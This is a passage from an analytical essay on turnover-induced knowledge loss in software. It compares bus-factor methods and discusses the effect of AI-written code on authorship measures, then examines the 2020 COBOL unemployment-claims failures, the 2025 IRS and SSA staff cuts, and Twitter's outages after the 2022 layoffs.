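Avelino's method gives people credit for old changes even if nothing they wrote is still in the file. Rigby, Zhou and colleagues, in *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss*, looked instead at who last changed each line of the current code. They count a line as abandoned if that person has left, and a file as abandoned if at least 90% of its lines are. To get a bus factor, a program draws 1,000 random groups of developers of each size and finds the smallest size at which losing one of these groups would leave more than half of the files abandoned. The weakness of line ownership is that a trivial edit counts as much as a thoughtful one. If Sam ran a tool that changed the spacing on every line of the payment-run file, he would own every line.

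A method by Valerio Cosentino and colleagues classifies developers by their share of the changes to a file. If *D* people have changed the file, anyone with at least 1/*D* of the changes is a primary developer, and anyone else with at least half that share is secondary. Both kinds count toward the file's bus factor, which the method then scales up to the whole project. Sam made 60% of the changes to the returned-payments file and Ruth made 40%, so Sam is primary and Ruth is secondary, although Avelino's formula ranks Ruth higher because she created the file.

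*A Comparison of Three Algorithms for Computing Truck Factors* (Ferreira, Valente and Ferreira, 2017) checked all three methods against answers from the developers of 35 open-source systems. Avelino's method exactly matched the developers' count of key people for 71% of the systems, Cosentino's for 69% and Rigby's for 34%. Avelino's was right for all 20 systems with one key developer, but for only 30% of the 13 systems with two to five, compared with 46% for Cosentino's.

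These figures overstate the accuracy of Avelino's method. Twenty of the 35 answers came from developers who had seen its estimate in the earlier survey and agreed with it. Ferreira and colleagues argue that this introduces no bias because the developers were free to disagree, and seven gave a different number. But people often accept a plausible number they are shown. Also, a program that always answered "one" would have been right for 57% of these systems.

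The comparison also puts Rigby's method at a disadvantage. One of the systems had 230 contributors and four key developers. There are over 113 million ways to choose four people from 230, so 1,000 random draws will almost certainly miss the right four. Rigby and colleagues also had a different main aim, which was to estimate how much a project loses in an unusually bad quarter. In a project at the telecommunications company Avaya, a typical quarter left 130 files abandoned, but they estimated that one quarter in twenty would leave at least 642. They had only eight quarters of data from Avaya, so the estimate of 642 is largely extrapolation. Nassif and Robillard, in *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects*, repeated the analysis on eight open-source projects and found the same general pattern of many small losses and a few very large ones. Abandoned files often stayed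 in the system for a long time.

This is more useful for planning operations than a single bus factor, because a manager who plans for the average quarter will be unprepared for the worst one.

### How many projects outlive their key developers

If the bus factor is a meaningful measure, projects should suffer when everyone it counts has left. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou et al., 2019) studied 1,932 popular GitHub projects and found that 315 (16%) had lost all their key developers at least once. Of those, 128 (41%) survived, meaning that they gained at least one new key developer. In 86% of the surviving projects, only one person filled that role.

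In 41% of the surviving projects, all the new key developers had contributed nothing before the loss. This counts against Naur's claim that nobody can rebuild a program's theory without the people who had it, although some of these newcomers could probably still ask the old developers questions. In a survey of 33 rescuers, the most common answer about what helped them was having friendly and active project owners or members. Five said they had trouble getting permission to change the project's main copy, sometimes because the people who could grant it had disappeared. An employer can prevent this loss of access much more easily than a loss of understanding.

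A much larger study seems to contradict the 16% figure. In *Myth*, Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024) applied the same bus factor program to 36,464 projects. They found that 89% had lost their whole core team at least once, and that only 27% of those had attracted a new core developer. The draft's full title described the seriousness of such losses as a myth, which is odd given the 27% recovery rate. The paper was published in 2025 as *Abandonment and Resilience*.

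Part of the difference comes from the choice of projects. Avelino and colleagues started with the 500 most popular projects in each of six programming languages, while Nourry and colleagues accepted any with two years of history, ten contributors and 20 "stars" from users. They also defined leaving differently. In the 2019 study, Avelino and colleagues counted developers as gone if their last commit came at least a year before the project's most recent one, so a project that stopped when its only developer quit would not count as having lost anyone. Nourry and colleagues went through each project year by year and counted developers as gone after a year without a commit. This rule covers dead projects, but it probably also counts people on a long break as gone. They cite a study of 18 projects in which 45% of core developers stopped for at least a year, and developers who had left had a 35%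 to 55% chance of coming back.

The true rate is probably somewhere between 16% and 89%, a range too wide to be much use. The studies also conflict on which projects recover: the survivors were younger than the others in the 2019 study and older in the larger one. In all of them, most projects depend on one person, and most of those that lose their key developers don't find new ones. Lost knowledge may not be the reason, because volunteers also leave software that is finished or no longer wanted, and a commit history can't distinguish those cases from a project that people wanted to continue but no longer understood.

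In *The Walking Packages* (2026), Freitas, Phifer and Fronchetti studied 810 code repositories for the Robot Operating System, a widely used set of building blocks for robot software. They counted a repository as inactive after 180 days without any activity.

| Contributors | Estimated share still active after five years |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 40.4% |
| 4 to 18 | 82.7% |
| More than 18 | 99.5% |
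| All repositories | 77.1% |

The differences are large, but survival partly explains the number of contributors, since a repository that lasts ten years has more time to attract people than one that lasts two. The sample also includes only packages in current versions of the system, which probably leaves out many that died early. The label "active" also overstates human involvement. Freitas and colleagues describe "zombie" months, in which no person committed any code but automated updates, comments or bug reports continued. On average, 11% of the repositories with human commits in one month became zombies the next.

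### Departures and defects

Most companies won't abandon a product because a few programmers resign, so it matters more to them whether the product gets worse. Audris Mockus (2010) studied this in a large telephone-switching software project at Avaya. Aranda (2011), in *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software*, reports that Mockus found customers were more likely to report defects in code if people had recently left the organization responsible for it. An influx of newcomers made no difference, perhaps because they start with simple tasks. The complexity of the code mattered more than any organizational change, but measures of such change still explained over 20% of the variation in how fault-prone the code was.

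The finding has not held up well elsewhere. Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby (2015), in *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects*, applied a similar model to Google's Chrome browser and got the opposite result. After they adjusted for the number of people who shared ownership of the code, both departures and arrivals were associated with fewer defects. In *Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software*, an analysis of five projects, it was newcomers' activity that was associated with lower quality.

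The circumstances at Avaya and Google may explain much of this. Avaya was experimenting with outsourcing at the time and layoffs were common, while the Chrome team was growing quickly. People who leave a growing team can hand over to colleagues who have time to listen. In a shrinking team, their work goes to people who are already busy, and the same cuts may reduce testing. Mockus's result is therefore consistent with defects caused by either lost knowledge or neglect.

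### What a commit history leaves out

All of these methods treat writing code as a sign of knowing it. In *Bus Factor In Practice*, Jabrayilzade, Tüzün and colleagues (2022) give the example of a senior engineer who writes hardly any code but reviews everyone else's and takes part in every discussion. This engineer may know more about the project than anyone else, yet could be missing from the list of key developers. Ferreira and colleagues found a real case in Symfony, a toolkit for building websites, where one key developer ranked only 22nd by number of commits but was well known for drawing other people into discussions.

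Jabrayilzade and colleagues therefore built a measure that also counts code reviews and meetings, and in which each contribution loses half its value in about five months. They tested it on 13 projects at their company, JetBrains. It matched the engineers' own estimates slightly better than Avelino's method did, but only 14 people answered, so the difference means little. Their survey of 269 engineers is more informative. Respondents ranked commits as the most important way of creating and sharing knowledge, followed by code reviews and discussions of reported problems. Most thought a project would be in trouble before 20% of its files had lost their authors, well short of the 50% threshold in Avelino's method.

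In their interviews, one engineer described a project that took up to six person-months to restart after nobody was left who understood it, and two said their teams had to rewrite parts from scratch. One of those two added that engineers who have left usually do answer questions, but too generally to help.

Even the extended measure has no data on who keeps the system running. The programmer who wrote a payment program may never have restarted it at night, a job that may fall every month to an administrator who has never committed a line of code. In many companies these people work in different departments. Configuration settings, supplier contacts and the order in which to restart servers may not be in the code. A system can therefore have a high bus factor even if only one person can restore the service.

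Departures are also less clear-cut than the methods assume. For *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice* (2021), Robillard interviewed 27 professionals at three companies and collected 41 situations in which someone's departure had caused a loss of knowledge. Some of the departures were temporary or partial. Others were transfers within the company that left the person too busy on a new project for former teammates to ask questions. Personnel records would show such a person as still employed, so an investigator applying the attribution test should check for transfers as well as resignations. Robillard calls modeling knowledge by source files "very approximate," which seems fair.

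### Code that no person wrote

Until recently, a programmer who added a large piece of code had usually written it and so had to understand it, at least for a while. When an AI system writes the code and a person approves it, the version history may still name that person as the author. Being named as the author was never perfect evidence of understanding the code, and it is much weaker evidence in these cases.

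In *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, Cury and Avelino (2025) simulated how copying code from generative AI might affect the bus factor. In files where programmers had left a link to a ChatGPT conversation, they found that an average of 39% of the code was copied exactly from ChatGPT's answers. They then took 24 prominent GitHub projects and removed 39% of the lines each developer had added to a random selection of files, on the assumption that people learn less from code they copy. They varied the share of affected files from 10% to 50%, which gave 120 results. The bus factor fell in 86 of them, typically by two people, and rose in one.

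The direction of the effect was nearly certain in advance, since taking credit away from developers can hardly make them look more knowledgeable. The effect was also small compared with that of choosing a different formula. Cury and Avelino scored authorship partly by the number of lines each person had added, and this formula gave the web toolkit Ruby on Rails a bus factor of 455 before they removed anything. Avelino's original method had put it at nine in 2016. Most of that difference surely comes from the formula rather than from Rails becoming safer. A manager can reasonably use one formula to watch a project over time, but should not take the number literally.

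Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, argues that AI has made every authorship-based measure invalid. An AI agent can now write a whole module, and the commit looks the same whether the person who merges it reviewed it carefully, glanced at it or didn't review it at all. Wheeler argues that no adjustment can fix this, because the commit history doesn't record whether that person understands the code. Subtracting the AI's share is also difficult, because agents don't always sign their work. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, are among those trying to detect unsigned commits.

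Wheeler is right that a commit no longer proves much by itself, but "invalid" is too strong without data. Someone who has merged fifty changes to a module, and dealt with the complaints afterward, probably still knows more about it than a colleague who has never opened it. Wheeler predicts that among systems with a lot of AI-written code, the bus factor will fail to predict how well teams resolve new kinds of incidents, while a measure of what people understand will succeed. Testing this could settle the matter, but Wheeler says nobody can do so yet, because no such measure exists for a whole team. A company could still test the claim about the bus factor today, by checking whether its bus factors predict recovery times and whether they did so better before its programmers adopted AI. The bus factor might turn out to be a poor predictor even for code that people wrote themselves, since none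 of the validation studies above tested it against recovery times.

Asking who is responsible for the code doesn't solve the problem either, because a team could have a named and willing owner for every module and still have nobody who can repair one. *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (2026), by Seo, Deldari and Mentis, reports a study of 30 people who felt less ownership of code the more an AI had contributed to it. Their willingness to answer for it in live systems changed much less.

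Wheeler suggests looking at what people can do, such as predicting how a system will behave in a new situation or finding where a change has to go, but admits that people can cram for a test like that. Any team can also note what had to wait until someone came back from holiday, which is a rougher check but hard to fake. In the JetBrains survey, engineers said it was common for projects to stall when a few people were sick or away.

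Avelino's removal procedure would also make sense for operations. A team can list each service and each serious kind of failure, with the names of everyone who has dealt with it in the past few years, and then cross people out. Ruth's name would have been the only one listed for payments that go to closed accounts.

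## COBOL systems and the 2020 unemployment claims

The events of spring 2020 give little support to the claim that states had let their COBOL programmers retire and could no longer run their own systems. Many people took an appeal from New Jersey as proof of this claim, but the state is one of the weaker examples. On April 4, as newly unemployed residents struggled to claim benefits, Governor Phil Murphy asked for volunteers with "cobalt" skills, The Register (2020) reported. He meant COBOL, a business programming language from 1959 that governments and banks still use, mostly on large central computers called mainframes.

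### Record claims and new rules to program

US states run their own unemployment benefit programs under federal rules. After the federal government declared an emergency on March 13, 2020, layoffs pushed claims far above what the states had planned for. Every remaining week of that year brought more new claims than the worst week between 1967 and the emergency (Navarrete, 2026, *COBOLing Together UI Benefits*). In New Jersey, claims rose by 1,600% within a week, according to WHYY's *Why N.J. wants coders fluent in a 60-year-old language*. The Connecticut Department of Labor usually received about 3,000 new claims a week, but it received more than 421,000 in six weeks.

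In late March, Congress also passed the CARES Act, which added $600 a week to every benefit the states paid, extended benefits by 13 weeks, and covered self-employed and gig workers, whom the ordinary programs excluded. Many policymakers would have preferred to replace a larger share of each person's lost wages. According to Navarrete, they chose a flat sum because reprogramming the state systems for anything else would have taken too long. As a result, the typical recipient received more than their old pay.

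Some states rationed access to their websites. The Markup's *How Unemployment Systems Are Failing Workers Around the Nation* (2020) reported that Illinois let people whose surnames began with A to M file on Sundays, Tuesdays and Thursdays. By the end of May, only 57% of the 33 million people seeking benefits had received any help, according to Century Foundation figures cited by The Markup. In 2019, fewer than 5% of first payments in any state took more than 70 days. From July to October 2020, at least 20% took that long, both in the states that still used COBOL and in those that had replaced it.

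### Which part of the system failed

A state claims system typically has a website that collects applications and an older program behind it that processes them and issues payments. In New Jersey, the visible problem was the website. The error messages in applicants' screenshots came from Java, a much newer language than COBOL, according to WIRED's *Can't File for Unemployment? Don't Blame Cobol* (2020). Many people may have got stuck before their claims reached any COBOL code. The state estimated that about half of all filers were getting a message to phone instead, according to News 12 New Jersey, and many callers could not get through. Governor Murphy did not say what was wrong with the COBOL code.

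Connecticut's mainframe program caused delays. Its benefit field had room for only three digits, because the average weekly benefit was about $100 when programmers wrote it in the 1980s. A $600 state benefit plus the $600 supplement came to $1,200, which did not fit. The CT Mirror (2020) also reports that any error in an application, such as an incomplete address, stopped the automatic review and sent the claim to a member of staff. About 135,000 of the 180,000 waiting claims were stuck for this reason.

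The department's own staff wrote new programs to deal with both problems. In late April the Office of Governor Ned Lamont (2020) announced that the first $600 payments had gone out, roughly a month after Congress approved them. The usual wait for a claim fell from six weeks to between one and three.

Connecticut had a greater shortage of people who understood claims than of people who understood COBOL. Its processing staff grew from 20 to more than 80, including retirees and former employees who had moved to other agencies, according to Government Technology's *Connecticut Software Upgrades Aim to Cut Unemployment Waits*. Labor commissioner Kurt Westby said new recruits needed a lot of training because claims could be very complicated.

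Wisconsin's labor department blamed its backlog of unemployment claims on decades-old software, but a Republican state senator called that "a complete lie" and blamed management and a lack of staff. Schulte (2020) rated the senator's claim half true in the PolitiFact article *Did software cause Wisconsin's unemployment backlogs?* Programmers had to code the new federal programs one at a time, but this delayed payments by only about a week. The lasting backlog came from a shortage of people to process claims.

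In Wisconsin, part of the staff shortage came from how little the software could do by itself. The state's system, which had about 8.6 million lines of code, rejected over 250,000 claims in 2020, compared with 50,000 to 100,000 in earlier years. A person had to look at each rejected claim, and the unit that did this work grew from 16 people to 140.

Florida had already replaced COBOL but also ran into trouble and fell back on paper applications, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Cobol Programmers Heed the Call to Support America's Overloaded Unemployment Systems* (2020).

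### What Navarrete measured

Michael Navarrete, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, estimated how much the old systems cost the economy. He found that 28 of the 50 states still used COBOL in their benefit systems in 2020. If claimants in those states waited longer for their money, people there should have spent less. He tested this with daily records covering about 10% of US credit and debit card spending, which show each state's spending relative to January 2020.

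His method, two-way fixed effects, fits an equation of this form:

spending(s,t) = β × COBOL(s) × Post(t) + controls + state effect(s) + day effect(t) + error

COBOL(s) is 1 if state *s* used COBOL and 0 otherwise. Post(t) is 1 from March 13 onward and 0 before. The state effect removes lasting differences between states, and the day effect removes anything that affected every state on the same day. β is then the extra change in spending in COBOL states once the emergency began. If spending fell by 10 points in those states and 7 in the others, β would be −3.

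The comparison is fair only if spending in both groups of states would otherwise have moved together. It did in the six weeks before the emergency. But the COBOL states leaned more Democratic, and people there stayed home more during the pandemic, which would have reduced their spending even with perfect benefit systems. When Navarrete adjusted for this using the 2016 Republican vote share, the estimated spending gap shrank by about a third.

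| What the estimate adjusts for | Extra fall in spending in COBOL states |
|---|---|
| State and day only | 4.1 points |
| Also the 2016 Republican vote share | 2.8 points |
| Also COVID-19 cases and deaths | 2.8 points |
| Also five state characteristics, such as poverty and education | 2.6 points |
| Also the unemployment rate | 2.4 points |

Navarrete prefers the estimate of a 2.8-point gap, which has a standard error of 1.3 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 5.4. He also assigned the COBOL label to 28 states at random 1,000 times, and compared with those results, the real one was significant only at the 10% level. Comparing each COBOL state with a weighted mix of similar states gave a larger gap of 3.7 to 4.8 points. The old systems therefore probably reduced spending, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

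The pattern across income groups fits only partly. The richest quarter of cardholders showed no clear effect, as expected, since they seldom lost their jobs. But the poorest quarter showed no clear effect either, though many of them needed the benefits badly. Navarrete suggests that the data for this group are noisier, or that poorer people kept applying because they needed the money too much to give up.

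Navarrete also found that after the emergency began, the share of first payments that took more than 70 days rose by 2.1 percentage points more in COBOL states than elsewhere. He regards this as a minimum because the records omit the time people spent trying to file. But the average share across all states was 18.7% from June to December, so most of the long waits would probably have happened even if every state had already replaced its system.

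Navarrete puts the cost to the economy at at least $40 billion, counting only the four months of the $600 supplement and only the kinds of spending usually paid for by card. Much larger figures still circulate. His draft *COBOLing Together Unemployment Insurance Benefits* (2021) put the fall in spending at 4.4%, and a passage quoted in the blog post *COBOL and Our Government* (2021) gave a loss of $181 billion. Larson's WIRED column *Don't Inhale* (2026) uses a figure of $105 billion and repeats the story that New Jersey had run out of COBOL developers.

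Navarrete argues that modernizing would have been far cheaper. Wisconsin signed a contract worth up to $16.5 million, and at that price all 28 states could have replaced their systems for under $500 million. In Michigan Public's *'COBOL Cowboys' Aim To Rescue Sluggish State Unemployment Systems* (2020), a former head of California's IT department put the price much higher, at $300 million to $400 million per system. Replacing all 28 would then cost between $8 billion and $11 billion, still well below $40 billion. New systems can also fail, as Florida's did.

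The study's main limitation for the question of lost knowledge is that it uses COBOL as a proxy for an unmodernized system. A state with such a system may also have a clumsy website, no mobile version, and aging hardware. The data don't show how many programmers each state employed, who had left, or what they knew, so the 2.8 points cannot measure a shortage of programmers. Navarrete does say there were too few programmers, citing the same news story that Michigan Public carried. In that story, New Jersey officials say 3,000 people applied to help and the state is now "sufficiently staffed on COBOL needs."

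An industry group, the Open Mainframe Project, also found 1,300 COBOL programmers, more than 100 of them within an hour of its announcement, according to Associations Now's *Your Digital Infrastructure Shouldn't Be Playing Catch Up* (2020). This is good evidence that COBOL programmers were available, but weaker evidence that operational knowledge was, because a volunteer who writes excellent COBOL still has to learn how a particular state calculates and pays its benefits.

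### Retirement or budget cuts

In *Built to Last*, the historian of technology Mar Hicks (2020) argues that COBOL was a convenient scapegoat. Its designers meant it to be easy to read so that later programmers could maintain the code, and New Jersey's COBOL program kept working while the Java website failed. In Hicks's account, states such as New Jersey lacked maintenance programmers because they had laid them off to save money, not because an older generation had retired.

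Hicks is persuasive about New Jersey's website but goes too far in writing that COBOL systems "didn't actually break down," because Connecticut's program could not pay the new benefit until somebody rewrote it. Hicks also gives no figures for the layoffs. The argument is a version of the neglect view, but it partly supports the other side too, since laid-off programmers take their knowledge with them just as retirees do. Hicks thinks the failures would very likely not have happened if the states had kept those programmers. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that the fault was in a different program, although Hicks adds that the programmers would probably have had to use their Java skills.

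In April 2020, The Verge found that Colorado had one full-time COBOL programmer and Rhode Island had three. Colorado could have been in serious trouble if that programmer had resigned, but the number is not evidence that an earlier resignation caused any delay.

The evidence from these states does not meet the attribution test for lost programming knowledge. In New Jersey, no one has identified anything about the COBOL program that a former employee knew and the remaining staff needed. Connecticut's staff could explain the three-digit limit and remove it themselves. Wisconsin's programmers made the requested changes, though slowly.

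Claims processing in Connecticut comes closer to being an example of lost tacit knowledge. The retirees and transferred staff had relevant experience and had left the unit, and the department valued them enough to bring them back. But 20 people could not have kept up with more than 20 times the usual number of claims even if nobody had retired. The department could also still reach its former staff, so it had not lost what they knew.

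Neglect explains Connecticut's delays somewhat better. The Connecticut Department of Labor reported that the state had been working since 2016 to replace its mainframe program and that the project was still behind schedule well into the pandemic. A new system would probably have processed more claims without human help. It is less clear that the state should have finished the work by March 2020. Kansas was also modernizing its system when the claims arrived, according to SHRM's *Desperate Need for COBOL Programmers During COVID-19 Underlines Importance of Workforce Planning* (2020).

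### Who still maintains COBOL

Claims about the age of COBOL programmers are based on very little data. The Michigan Public story says, without giving a source, that more of them are retired than working. It profiles the COBOL Cowboys, a group run by a 78-year-old who keeps a list of 350 veterans. But Hicks points to a Facebook group for COBOL programmers in which most members are between 25 and 35. Neither group shows who is maintaining the systems, because a club for veterans attracts older people and a Facebook group probably attracts younger ones.

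The statistics on the world's dependence on COBOL are old too. Michigan Public and The Verge both repeated the claim that 95% of ATM swipes rely on it, and The Verge added that 43% of banking systems do. Increment's *It's COBOL all the way down* traces such percentages to companies that make money from maintaining COBOL. Counts from single institutions are more reliable, but the best known date from 2012, when the Bank of New York Mellon reported 343 million lines, and 2014, when the US Social Security Administration (SSA) reported about 60 million. Line counts don't measure how many people a system needs or how many of its current staff understand it.

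Banks rarely publish the ages or numbers of their COBOL staff, so outsiders can't tell how close they are to a shortage. According to Increment, the Bank of New York Mellon was still hiring COBOL programmers in 2018. Replacing the code is expensive. Commonwealth Bank of Australia reportedly spent five years and US$750 million moving its core software off COBOL.

The US government has better records, although they describe systems more fully than people. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) lists the 11 federal legacy systems (old systems still in use) most in need of modernization. Eight used outdated programming languages, and agencies had complete plans to replace only three of the 11. The Treasury Department's two systems on the list, aged 59 and 51, use COBOL and assembly language, which is closer to machine code. GAO says that the number of people with the skills to support them is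 shrinking, but gives no count. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernizing three of the ten systems GAO had identified in 2019.

An earlier GAO report contains a more specific example of lost skill. According to DevX's *Report Calls Out U.S. Government for Aging Technology*, the SSA had to rehire retired developers to maintain one COBOL application because none of its younger developers knew how. This case meets the first two parts of the attribution test, since the retirees had the skill and had left, but not the third, because the SSA got them back in time.

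### The 2025 departures from the IRS and Social Security

In 2025 the Trump administration cut the federal workforce, largely by paying people to leave. Both the SSA and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) depend heavily on old COBOL systems. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, TIGTA (2026), counted 31,273 departures from the IRS between January 2025 and January 2026, about 30% of its staff. The IRS hired around 2,000 people in the same period.

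The Washington Times (2026) reported that roughly 8,600 of those who left had worked at the agency for at least 21 years, and that 40% of employees aged 55 or over departed. The agency decided it could not do without 422 of the people who had taken buyouts, and rehired them.

The IRS IT department lost 29% of its staff, and the agency reassigned another 13% against their wishes, according to FedScoop's *IRS IT department has shrunk 42% under Trump*. In October 2025 the department had 7,135 employees, almost the same as the 7,091 it had in October 2021, according to TIGTA. It had hired many people in between, so the similar headcount does not mean that its staff were as experienced as before.

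The 2026 tax filing season was the next test, and the IRS also had to carry out a new tax law for it. The agency's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, told the Senate that the season was the most successful in history and that the staff cuts had done no harm, which Senate Democrats dispute. In written testimony quoted in CFO Brew's *The IRS leaned on senior employees during critical staffing shortages*, he said the agency had cut $2 billion from its IT budget "without any operational disruptions."

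Bisignano had an obvious interest in saying so, but there are no reports of a major system failure to contradict him. Missing knowledge should cause trouble when staff change old programs to fit a new law, so the season is evidence against the prediction of quick collapse. It is only weak evidence about rare failures, because one season gives them few chances to happen.

The number of tax returns and related items waiting for processing rose by about a third between December 2024 and December 2025, which TIGTA attributes to the staff cuts and a government shutdown. The IRS temporarily moved about 1,200 employees into understaffed jobs, more than half from pay grades that often include supervisors and technical specialists. A backlog like this mostly reflects a shortage of staff, but specialists who are processing returns also have less time to do their own work or teach it to others.

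The SSA's staff fell by 13% in a year, to 49,880 in January 2026, according to CBPP's *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*. CBPP, a think tank strongly critical of the cuts, says the losses included more than 1,100 IT workers. By April the agency had 49,356 employees, according to slides from Brookings (2026).

The Social Security Administration's (SSA) website had several outages in spring 2025, and some recipients saw a false message that they were not receiving payments. CNN's *Social Security targets tech team for cuts* quoted a former employee who warned that recovery takes longer when people with institutional knowledge leave. That may well be true in general, but it fits these outages poorly because the agency was still planning the cuts to its technology staff when they happened. CNN also linked one of the longer outages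 to an update of the identity checks. According to AlterNet's *'Cracks beginning to show'*, the SSA later said it had kept the site running around the clock since then, which, if true, means the site became more reliable as more staff left.

The clearest effects so far are in work that depends on people. The number of disability appeals waiting for a hearing rose by more than 73,000 between January 2025 and February 2026, to nearly 344,000, while the agency lost 13% of the judges who decide them. The agency also moved staff from other jobs to its phone lines with only a few hours of training, though many of them had never served the public. A new claims representative typically needs two years to learn the job, so much of this experience will be slow to replace, as it was in Connecticut.

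The SSA also has few new employees to learn from those who remain. It hired fewer than 100 people in 2025, under 2% of its usual number. At the start of 2026, fewer than 850 of its staff were in their first two years of federal service. On March 1, 2026, it was publicly recruiting for only eight roles, all in information technology.

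## Twitter after the 2022 layoffs

Twitter lost roughly three-quarters of its staff in the four months after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022, compared with about 30% in a year at the IRS. The remaining engineers kept changing its software throughout. If operational knowledge leaves with people, such a company should have more failures and take longer to recover from them. But this was an uncontrolled test, because nobody can observe how Twitter would have performed if it had kept its staff.

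Reports agree that Twitter had about 7,500 employees when Musk arrived. According to Data Center Dynamics, he soon fired about half of them, and more than a thousand others quit after he demanded "long hours at high intensity." The team behind the core computing services shrank from more than 100 people to four. By the end of February 2023, the company had fewer than 2,000 employees, according to *‘Sometimes things break’*, a New York Times article republished in Jordan News. Figures in Digital Trends imply about 1,800. Some current and former employees have put the cuts at 80% or 90%, which would leave 1,500 or 750 people, but the evidence best supports a cut of three-quarters.

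Many users expected the site to collapse, and #RIPTwitter and #GoodbyeTwitter trended, but it stayed up. Techdirt (2023), a blog strongly critical of Musk, wrote that predictions of a complete shutdown had never made much sense.

### Why the site stayed up

The best explanation comes from Matthew Tejo, who spent five years at Twitter as a site reliability engineer, keeping services running and automating their upkeep. For four of those years he was the only such engineer on the team that ran the caches, servers that hold copies of frequently requested data so that slower systems don't have to produce it each time. The caches handled most of the site's traffic.

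In *Why Twitter Didn't Go Down*, Tejo recalls that when he started, he replaced old machines by working through a spreadsheet of server names. He and his colleagues gradually turned that work into software. If a cache needs 100 servers and one breaks, a program called Mesos detects the failure and another, Aurora, finds a replacement. Other tools spread the servers out so that one power fault can't stop too many of them, send repair requests to technicians, and prevent more machines from being taken out of service when too many are already down. The team received perhaps one alert a week that needed a person, and it was almost never critical. Twitter also had a lot of spare capacity, with two data centers that, according to Tejo, could each carry the whole site.

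This supports the routines view, since much of what Tejo knew about broken servers remained in his tools. He is describing his own work, but Luu and Yue (2022) provide some independent support. They collected the 12 most serious incidents involving Twitter's caches between 2012 and 2022, and the latest one they describe is from June 2018. Still, such automation handles only the failures its designers expected. Tejo wondered whether the technicians who repair the machines were still there, and he was sure that there were some hidden bugs.

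### Fragility before the layoffs

Twitter had also lost operational knowledge while it was fully staffed. In 2011 its engineers traced a fault partly to cache servers that used a single processor core to handle all incoming network traffic. They fixed it with a setting that spread the work across several cores. In January 2013 the company added cache servers without that setting, and the site went down for three and a half hours. The engineers decided to make the setting the default only after this outage. Luu and Yue found that incompletely applied fixes were a common theme in such incidents. Links to incident documents also broke over time. Those from the past few years usually worked, but hardly any from 2012 did.

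In a 2022 whistleblower complaint, Peiter Zatko, whom Twitter had fired as security chief that January, alleged that the company had no plan "to cold-boot or recover from even minor overlapping data center failure," according to excerpts in *Twitter Whistleblower Revelations*. A cold boot means restarting everything from nothing. If all the centers went offline, according to a passage quoted by CBS News, recovery could take weeks of round-the-clock work or never happen. Zatko also alleged that such an outage had nearly occurred in spring 2021. Axios' *Nightmare scenarios from whistleblower's Twitter complaint* (2022) reported that Parag Agrawal, Twitter's chief executive at the time, called the allegations inaccurate.

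Zatko was in a dispute with the company, so his account should be treated with some caution. If he was right, nobody at Twitter knew how to restart the whole site even before the layoffs, so the layoffs could not have removed that knowledge.

A smaller failure tested Twitter's spare capacity in September 2022, when extreme heat shut down its Sacramento data center. The Portland and Atlanta centers kept the site running, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Twitter's data center knocked out by extreme heat in California* (2022), although Data Center Dynamics reported an outage. A Twitter vice president warned engineers that the company might not be able to serve all users if it lost another center. This suggests that Twitter had less spare capacity than Tejo describes.

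### Seven outages in ten weeks

Platformer's *How a single engineer brought down Twitter on Monday* lists six high-profile outages in early 2023. The table adds the December 2022 outage.

| Date | What users saw | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| December 28, 2022 | Some were logged out or could not see replies | Closure of the Sacramento data center |
| January 23, 2023 | Android users could not load or post tweets | None given |
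| February 8 | A message that they had reached the daily limit for tweets | Deleted data |
| February 15 | Tweets stopped loading | A change released too widely |
| February 18 | The timeline broke and replies disappeared | None given |
| March 1 | The timeline stopped working | None given |
| March 6 | Links, images and a tool for professional users failed | A bad configuration change |

All four outages with a reported cause followed something a person did. None began with a broken server, the kind of fault that Tejo's tools handle. A loss of preventive knowledge at Twitter would produce this pattern, but haste would too.

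Twitter shut down its Sacramento data center on December 24, 2022, and a widespread outage followed four days later. Musk told the BBC that he had thought the centers were interchangeable, but that many things "were hard-coded to this one server center" (Gordon, 2023, *Elon Musk reveals the ‘biggest crisis’ he’s faced in his 6 months*), meaning that programs referred to Sacramento directly instead of looking up which center to use. Musk told his biographer, Walter Isaacson, that there were 70,000 such references, but he is the only source for that figure.

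At least one former employee knew about the problem. When news of the planned closure broke, Gerard Taylor recalled in a post quoted by Data Center Dynamics that many configuration files named only Sacramento, and he predicted "at least one outage guaranteed." The case meets the first two parts of the attribution test, and the evidence is unusually strong because it dates from before the failure.

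It fails the third part, because Musk had plenty of warning from people who still worked there. Techdirt's *The Batshit Crazy Story Of The Day Elon Musk Decided To Personally* quotes Isaacson's account of a meeting at which a manager said Twitter needed six to nine months to leave Sacramento safely. Musk gave her 90 days. When she began to list the obstacles, he told her it was making his brain hurt. He later flew to Sacramento and started unplugging servers himself. Musk complained afterward that nobody had told him about the hard-coded references. That may be true, but he had cut the manager off while she was explaining why the move would take time.

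It is unclear why the site apparently coped without Sacramento in September but not in December. Perhaps jobs tied to that center could tolerate a short interruption but not a permanent closure. Or perhaps the engineers who handled the September failure had left by December, which would be a loss of knowledge. Musk also announced "significant backend server architecture changes" on the day of the December outage, according to Platformer's *New cracks emerge in Elon Musk's Twitter*, so the closure may not have been the only cause.

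On February 8, 2023, an employee accidentally deleted data for an internal service that limits how much each user can post. The team that ran the service had left in November, according to Platformer's *Elon Musk fires a top Twitter engineer over his declining view count*. During the outage, an employee told Fortune (2023) that engineers were suggesting various causes, including changes to the interface for outside developers and a data center failure. Engineers took several hours to diagnose the problem and restore the data from a backup, according to the New York Times article. Posting came back after about 30 minutes, while following and messaging took longer, according to Prakash (2023) in *Twitter’s Wednesday outage was reportedly because an employee accidentally deleted data*.

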